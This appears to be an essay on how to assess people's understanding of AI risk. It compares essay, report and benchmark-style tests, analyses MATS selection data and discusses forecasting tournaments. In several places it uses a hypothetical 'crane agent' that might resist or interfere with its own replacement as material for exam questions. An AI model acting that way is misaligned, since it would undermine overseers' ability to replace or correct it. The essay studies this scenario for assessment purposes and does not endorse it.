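Hume's colleagues suggested banning AI from the test. He refused, partly because a ban would be hard to enforce and partly because he wanted candidates to show what they could add under the conditions of the job. Others suggested requiring candidates to beat Claude's score by a wide margin. He worried that people would spend half of the two hours reading the problem while Claude was already solving it, so their best strategy might be to watch.

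A longer task gives people more chance to contribute. Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of AI models, sets his own application task for MATS. For applications due in August 2025, he asked people to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, investigating a research problem of their choice, plus up to two more hours writing a summary. He strongly recommended using AI for coding and writing, because he wanted to see how well applicants would do research with the tools they would use in practice. They remained responsible for the quality of their work, and he said he would reject reports that read like careless AI output.

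Nanda's ideal application teaches him something new, which is a harder standard for a model to meet than a rubric with familiar items. That standard also depends on his judgement, and he admits that the process is very noisy. He also uses evidence beyond the report. DMANET's *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025) announced a five-week online programme for about 32 of the summer applicants, some of whom would continue to the full fellowship. In the previous round, the programme ended with a two-week research project in pairs, and the results largely determined who continued. Hiding a lack of understanding from a research partner for two weeks is much harder than hiding it from someone reading a report.

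Nanda's task measures the combined work of a person and a model. That suits a fellowship whose members will use AI every day, but not a certificate of understanding, because a candidate with a good model and little knowledge may do as well as one who knows the subject. The task may also favor people who can pay for a more expensive subscription. According to Journal du Net, a subscription that included Fable 5.1 cost at least $100 a month in September, while one that included GPT-6 Astra cost $20. An examiner can remove most of this advantage by giving everyone the same model and the same usage limit.

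The examiner can also give every candidate the same AI-written analysis and ask what is wrong with it. For example, the analysis might report that the crane agent never resisted replacement in 200 trials, while the log shows that the agent never received any information about the replacement. The trials therefore didn't test what it would do if it knew. GPT-6 Astra's mistake with the missing answers suggests that models can overlook such problems in their own experiments. A second model might still catch this one, particularly if the question hints that there is something to find, so candidates should explain their criticism aloud.

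Some engineering instructors already combine the two approaches. Students may use AI on a take-home assignment but must then explain their results in an individual oral exam. This keeps the assignment realistic and tests whether students understand their work, but it requires interviewing every student.

### Three formats and four threats

The ratings below are rough judgements of how much each threat could help a candidate who took the test at home and wasn't questioned afterwards. Supervising essays and fixed question sets would lower the risk of AI-written answers. Reports take too long to supervise, so a live defence would work better for them. Neither measure would do much to counter coaching.

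| Format | Memorised answers | Leaked questions | Coaching | AI-written answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded essay | Medium: a prepared argument suits a familiar topic but not a new case | High: a test with one or two questions can leak completely | High: candidates can learn the rubric and the graders' opinions | High: a model can write the whole essay |
| Critiqued report | Medium: borrowed threat models and stock objections earn some marks | Low if candidates choose their own topics, high if they all criticise the same report | High: mentors and teammates can supply the ideas | High: a model can write the report and the replies to critics |
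| Benchmark-style test | High for published questions, low for new variants | Medium: a large question bank limits the gain from each leak | Medium: practice teaches the syllabus but also the examiner's favourite answers | High: a model can answer most questions that have an answer key |

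## Do good scores predict good work or good judgement?

Mentors are somewhat more likely to choose MATS applicants who score well on its tests, but there is little evidence that those applicants go on to do better work. Nobody appears to have checked whether the scores predict good judgement about AI risk. Forecasting tournaments compare people's judgement with what happens, but so far accurate and inaccurate forecasters have held much the same views about extreme risks.

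### One pool of applicants, several tests

MATS gave several kinds of test to one pool of people in its summer 2026 round, which makes the tests easier to compare than tests from different programmes. MATS describes three stages:

1. About 2,200 people described their background and chose tracks, such as empirical research or policy. An AI model screened out those who clearly fell short.
2. AI models graded the remaining applications with rubrics. On the empirical track, research skills made up half of the application score, technical skills 35% and soft skills 15%. Roughly the top 600 advanced.
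3. The finalists applied to particular groups of mentors, and each group ranked the applicants it wanted. MATS made about 120 offers and put some 63 other people on a waiting list.

The table shows how well each score predicted whether at least one mentor group would rank an applicant. "Finalists" are the 791 people who reached the last stage on the empirical track, including some whom MATS advanced despite low application scores.

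| Score | Who | People | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking AI risks against a reference order | All applicants | 2,199 | 0.646 | 0.607 to 0.688 |
| Ranking AI risks against a reference order | Finalists | 791 | 0.612 | 0.562 to 0.661 |
| Number of kinds of AI safety programme attended | All applicants | 2,203 | 0.525 | 0.501 to 0.547 |
| Number of kinds of AI safety programme attended | Finalists | 791 | 0.518 | 0.494 to 0.542 |
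| Research-judgement test | Finalists who took it | 393 | 0.634 | 0.570 to 0.694 |
| Coding test | Finalists who took it | 676 | 0.606 | 0.552 to 0.661 |
| Policy writing test | Policy and governance applicants who took it | 82 | 0.533 | 0.378 to 0.685 |
| Application score | Finalists | 791 | 0.678 | 0.631 to 0.724 |

In MATS's data, mentor groups ranked 15.1% of the applicants who scored in the top fifth for matching the reference order of risks, and 3.8% of those who scored in the bottom fifth. The first rate is about four times the second, but only about a third of the applicants mentors wanted scored in the top fifth.

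The number of kinds of programme attended was almost useless, probably because the count gives a year of research the same weight as a short course. MATS's *Does signal-agreement predict ranking better than any single signal?* reports a higher AUC of 0.572 for finalists, perhaps because it counted the programmes differently, but that is the lowest of the five scores it compares.

The research-judgement test did about as well as the application score, which had an AUC of 0.624 among the same 393 people. According to MATS, the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.03, so they seem to measure different things. MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* finds that using both raises the AUC to 0.669, although the gain could be due to chance. The test would probably have done slightly better without the 24 people flagged for misusing AI, who scored well but were rarely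 chosen. But the test was optional, and mentors ranked 26% of those who took it and 11% of the other finalists, so it might work less well if everyone had to take it.

The interval for the policy writing test is so wide that the test could be fairly useful, useless or slightly harmful. MATS's *Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships* concludes that the 16 people whom mentors ranked had visibly higher scores than the other 66, but in the table it draws on, both groups have a mean of 3.2 and a median of 3.5.

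An AI model's rating of research skills did much better on those tracks. MATS's *Does the policy/governance rubric work?* reports an AUC of 0.79 among 423 applicants, and mentors ranked none of the 91 people with low ratings. But if MATS used that rating to decide who advanced, mentors never evaluated many of those 91.

Several weak scores together may be more useful than one. For each finalist, MATS counted how many of five scores were above the median. Mentors ranked 9% of the finalists with no scores above the median and 67% of those with all five, though only 24 people had all five. Part of this difference comes from who took the optional test, because anyone who skipped it could not have all five. The count had an AUC of 0.680, almost the same as the application score's.

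### What mentors choose people for

Mentors rank applicants with a particular project in mind. MATS found that groups studying the inner workings of models favoured applicants with strong mathematics and research skills, while groups working on keeping AI systems under control favoured software engineering and soft skills. An applicant who understood AI risk very well but could not program would be a poor choice for many mentors.

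The risk ranking gives higher scores to people who agree with the reference order, which may be why it predicts mentors' choices. Suppose Ana and Ben understand the crane agent equally well, but Ana worries most about loss of control and Ben about a small group using AI to seize power. If the reference order starts with loss of control, Ana scores higher. A mentor who works on loss of control may also prefer her because she will be keener on the project. The score would then predict the mentor's choice without measuring any difference in understanding.

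MATS could check this by giving finalists a reasoning question with stated premises, like the one about the crane agent that plans a month ahead. If the risk ranking still predicted mentors' choices among finalists who did equally well on that question, it would be measuring something other than reasoning, such as shared priorities or enthusiasm.

MATS recommends keeping the risk ranking as a cheap and effective screen. It is cheap, but rejecting the bottom fifth would have excluded about 17 of the 189 applicants mentors wanted, and perhaps some of the better-informed dissenters.

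### Did high scorers do better work?

MATS has better evidence about later work for its coding test, which it bought from the company CodeSignal. In three earlier cohorts, the test predicted who got in but not how mentors rated them during the programme. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* gives these figures:

| Cohort | AUC for admission | Applicants | Rank correlation with mentors' ratings | Fellows |
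|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seventh | 0.709 | 499 | -0.11 | 57 |
| Eighth | 0.703 | 894 | -0.18 | 70 |
| Ninth | 0.783 | 924 | 0.02 | 71 |

The correlation across all three cohorts combined is about -0.09, with a 95% interval from roughly -0.23 to 0.06. A coding test isn't supposed to measure understanding of AI risk, so it doesn't have to predict ratings of safety knowledge. But one would expect it to predict how well fellows carried out their research, and those correlations were also slightly negative in all three cohorts.

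The summer 2026 application score was no better at predicting results on an outside test. One mentor group, run jointly by Anthropic and OpenAI, sent some finalists a five-hour engineering test that it had designed independently of MATS's rubric. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports a rank correlation of 0.05 between the two scores among the 87 people who completed the test, with an interval from -0.17 to 0.26. The coding test's correlation with the engineering test was 0.15, which could also be due to chance.

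Combining many parts of an application improved prediction somewhat. MATS found that together they accounted for 8% of the variation in mentors' ratings in the seventh cohort, 34% in the eighth and 26% in the ninth. MATS summarises this as less than 25%, but the figures for the eighth and ninth cohorts are higher. The true predictive power is probably lower than these figures, because a model with many features can fit chance patterns in a small group. With 55 fellows and seven features unrelated to the ratings, chance alone would account for about 13% of the variation (7/54).

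According to MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)*, reviewers' ratings of applicants' past publications were the most consistent predictor of both mentors' ratings and later publications. This is plausible, since people who have published research know how to finish it. Marks for fellows' research plans barely predicted either outcome.

Medicine has a similar problem. *A Critical Disconnect*, by Burkhardt, Parekh and colleagues, compared application data with the performance of new doctors at five emergency medicine programmes and found that the selection factors did not correlate with performance. The doctors, like MATS fellows, had all passed a demanding selection process before anyone measured their work.

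### Comparing people who are already alike

A test can look useless among successful applicants even if it was very useful for choosing them. Suppose eight applicants score 1 to 8 on a test, and their later work would rank as follows, with 8 the best:

| Applicant | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Quality of work | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 7 |

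The rank correlation is 0.90 among all eight, 0.60 among the top four scorers and -1 among the top two. A fellowship that admits only the top two might conclude from its own fellows that the test picks the wrong people. Statisticians call this problem range restriction.

Range restriction probably can't explain all of the weak result on the engineering test. A standard correction multiplies the correlation *r* by *u*/√(1 + *r*²(*u*² − 1)), where *u* is how many times more widely scores vary among all applicants than among those tested. If *u* were 2, the corrected correlation would be only about 0.1, but the top of the interval would rise from 0.26 to nearly 0.5. With 87 people, MATS can't rule out that the application score is a decent predictor of engineering ability.

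Selection can also create negative correlations. For example, a fellowship might mark applicants out of ten for coding and for safety knowledge, and admit anyone whose marks total at least 14. A fellow with 5 for coding must then have at least 9 for safety knowledge, while one with 9 for coding needs only 5. Even if the two skills are unrelated among applicants, better coders among those admitted will tend to know less about safety. This may be why coding scores in MATS's eighth cohort had a correlation of -0.33 with mentors' ratings of safety knowledge, although the ninth cohort shows no such pattern.

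The best remedy is to admit some people with lower scores and see how they do. MATS tried a limited version of this when it let 118 applicants with low application scores into the final stage. Mentors ranked 11% of them, compared with 19% of all finalists. The scores evidently had some value, but the usual cut would have excluded about a dozen people mentors wanted. Choosing the low scorers by lottery would make the comparison cleaner, and following them through the programme would show whether the mentors were right.

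### Scores that mentors may have seen

Suppose MATS tosses a coin for each of 100 applicants and labels 50 of them "strong" and 50 "weak" as a result. If mentors choose 20 applicants and ignore the labels, they would take about ten from each group. If the labels sway them slightly, they might choose 14 "strong" applicants and six "weak" ones. The coin toss would then predict their choices with an AUC of 0.625, about the same as the research-judgement test.

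Admission is a contaminated outcome because the score influenced the decision it was supposed to predict. MATS thinks reviewers in the earlier cohorts probably looked at coding scores, which would help explain why the scores predicted admission but not later ratings. Mentors also seem to have known at least some research-judgement test results, since MATS says they disregarded high scores when there was evidence of AI misuse.

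MATS could hide the scores until mentors had finished their rankings. If mentors insisted on seeing them, MATS could hide them for a random half of applicants and calculate the AUC for only that half. The engineering test is more trustworthy in this respect because it came from a separate process, but it can't show whether anyone understands AI risk.

### One impression, several ratings

Even if mentors never see a score, the halo effect in their four ratings can make an accurate test look wrong. Suppose Ana writes excellent code but has thought little about AI risk, while Ben writes mediocre code but has thought a lot about AI risk. Their mentor, who has mostly discussed bugs with them, gives Ana 9 for research execution and 8 for safety knowledge, and gives Ben 5 for both. A test that correctly scored Ben higher on safety knowledge would appear inaccurate because it disagreed with the mentor's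 ratings.

In every cohort MATS analysed, ratings of safety knowledge contributed about as much to the overall impression as ratings of research execution. MATS therefore suggests predicting the average of the four ratings and not worrying much about each one. That makes sense for choosing fellows whom mentors will like, but it means not finding out who understands risk.

For that purpose, fellows could write anonymous answers to a new case at the end of the programme, and somebody who has never met them could mark the answers. The marks would still be noisy, but they would not depend on whether a fellow's code ran.

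### Questions about the future

Forecasting is a benchmark-style test that avoids some of these problems because events determine the answers. Candidates give probabilities for things that have not happened yet, and the examiner scores them once the outcomes are known. Nobody can memorise or leak the answers beforehand, and the examiner doesn't have to decide which experts are right.

The Brier score is a common way to mark a forecast. It is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Exaggerating confidence makes the expected score worse. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect to score 0.21 by saying so and 0.30 by claiming to be certain it will happen.

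The largest tournament on extreme risks was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either experts in fields such as AI and biosecurity or "superforecasters," people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They answered 172 questions, discussed their reasons and could earn money by persuading others.

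The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. They put the chance of a catastrophe at 20% and 9%, respectively. The two groups disagreed most about AI, and few people changed their minds over four months of discussion.

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI systems actually achieved:

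| Question | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. But both expected cheaper green hydrogen and more carbon capture than there turned out to be, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. They easily beat educated members of the public, but the typical participant did no better than a program that predicted no change or one that extended current trends.

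Experience may help forecasters. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an earlier forecasting experiment by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt, in which machine learning researchers became better calibrated in the second year while superforecasters continued to underestimate progress on benchmarks. But surprises have continued. Zvi records in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Yudkowsky remarked in November 2026 that, a week before an AI-assisted proof appeared, forecasters had still expected the hypothesis to remain unproven until 2035.

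### Short-run accuracy and extreme risks

In the tournament, the best short-run forecasters didn't agree about extinction. The correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero.

Short-run questions can decide between two views only if the views predict different answers. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that experts and superforecasters often agreed on the tournament's short-run questions but disagreed strongly about the extinction risks those questions were meant to help assess.

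The AI questions are a partial exception. Experts gave the Olympiad gold medal nearly four times the probability that superforecasters did, so the result counts in favour of their view of AI progress. But fast progress is only one premise of the argument for catastrophe. Thorstad could have predicted the medal and still doubted that capable AI systems would seek power. Anyone who expected language models to improve quickly would also have done well on all four questions, so the results aren't four independent successes.

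Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports on a survey that asked 421 people to forecast AI progress in 2025. Most of them worked in or studied AI, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every job would lead to an extremely bad outcome. Their median forecast was almost exactly right on two of five benchmarks, including FrontierMath (40% against an actual 40.7%), but much too low for the combined revenue of three leading AI companies ($16 billion against $30.4 billion a year). People who expected AI able to do every job by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later, so the results did little to show which group was more likely to be right about the next decade.

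Forecasts of human extinction by 2100 can be scored only if humanity survives, and even then the scores would be weak evidence of who had better judgement. A forecaster who gave extinction a 1% chance would get a Brier score of 0.0001, and one who gave it 6% would get 0.0036 (lower is better). But survival is 99% likely on the first view and 94% likely on the second, so it would be only very slight evidence for the first.

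People also find very small probabilities hard to express. A commenter on the tournament's announcement pointed out that members of the public gave extinction estimates about a million times lower when the question asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages. An employee of the institute replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but that the effect was probably smaller for the tournament's participants. Even an effect a thousand times smaller would be larger than the sixfold gap between 1% and 6%.

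Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people may look for evidence that confirms their views when an embarrassing result is unlikely. They found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, which fits this explanation. The same pattern would also fit a sincere belief that the danger will come suddenly, after years in which the worried and the unworried would expect to see the same things.

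The tournament had one measure that didn't require waiting for outcomes, which was how well participants predicted each other's forecasts. This is a little like an ideological Turing test with numbers. Those who did it best gave lower estimates of every extreme risk, and Karger and colleagues found that people very worried about AI overestimated how worried others were. This doesn't show that the worried participants understood less, because most participants gave low estimates, and someone with a low estimate could score well by assuming that everyone else agreed. A person can also know that sceptics say 1% without being able to explain why.

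### Using forecasts to test candidates

A fellowship can't wait three years to choose its fellows, and it needs many questions to tell candidates apart. Suppose each event in a series has a 70% chance of happening, and one candidate always says 70% while another always says 60%. The first candidate will score better on average, but needs about 230 independent questions to have a 95% chance of being ahead.

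A shorter test can identify people likely to forecast well. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* describes a one-hour assessment that explains 75% of the variation in forecasters' accuracy. It measures abilities such as using base rates (how often similar things have happened before). Two thirds of superforecasters scored in the top quarter, so a cut-off there would miss the other third. But the answers to base-rate questions already exist, so they can leak. The test also measures general forecasting ability, and superforecasters were no better than experts at predicting AI progress.

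Candidates can now get good forecasts from AI as well. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting competition, on 5 September, and other AIs came second and fifth. Candidates can't memorise the answers to a forecasting test, but they could have an AI produce them, so an examiner would have to supervise the test like any other exam.

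Questions about what would happen under some condition may be harder to delegate to AI. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, researchers thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at these questions. Such questions are also closer to safety reasoning, which is largely about what would change if a system or its surroundings were different.

An examiner could ask such questions about an experiment that nobody has run yet. For example, candidates could predict how often the crane agent will interfere with its replacement in 100 trials if it knows about Friday, if it doesn't, and if it knows but can't leave itself notes. The examiner would run the trials after the exam and have the answers within days. Candidates should also explain their forecasts, because a badly reasoned forecast of 5% may turn out to be more accurate than a well-reasoned 15%. The results would depend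 on the model that runs the cranes, so someone who had used it a lot would have an advantage. A good score would then show little about how well that person could predict a much more capable model.
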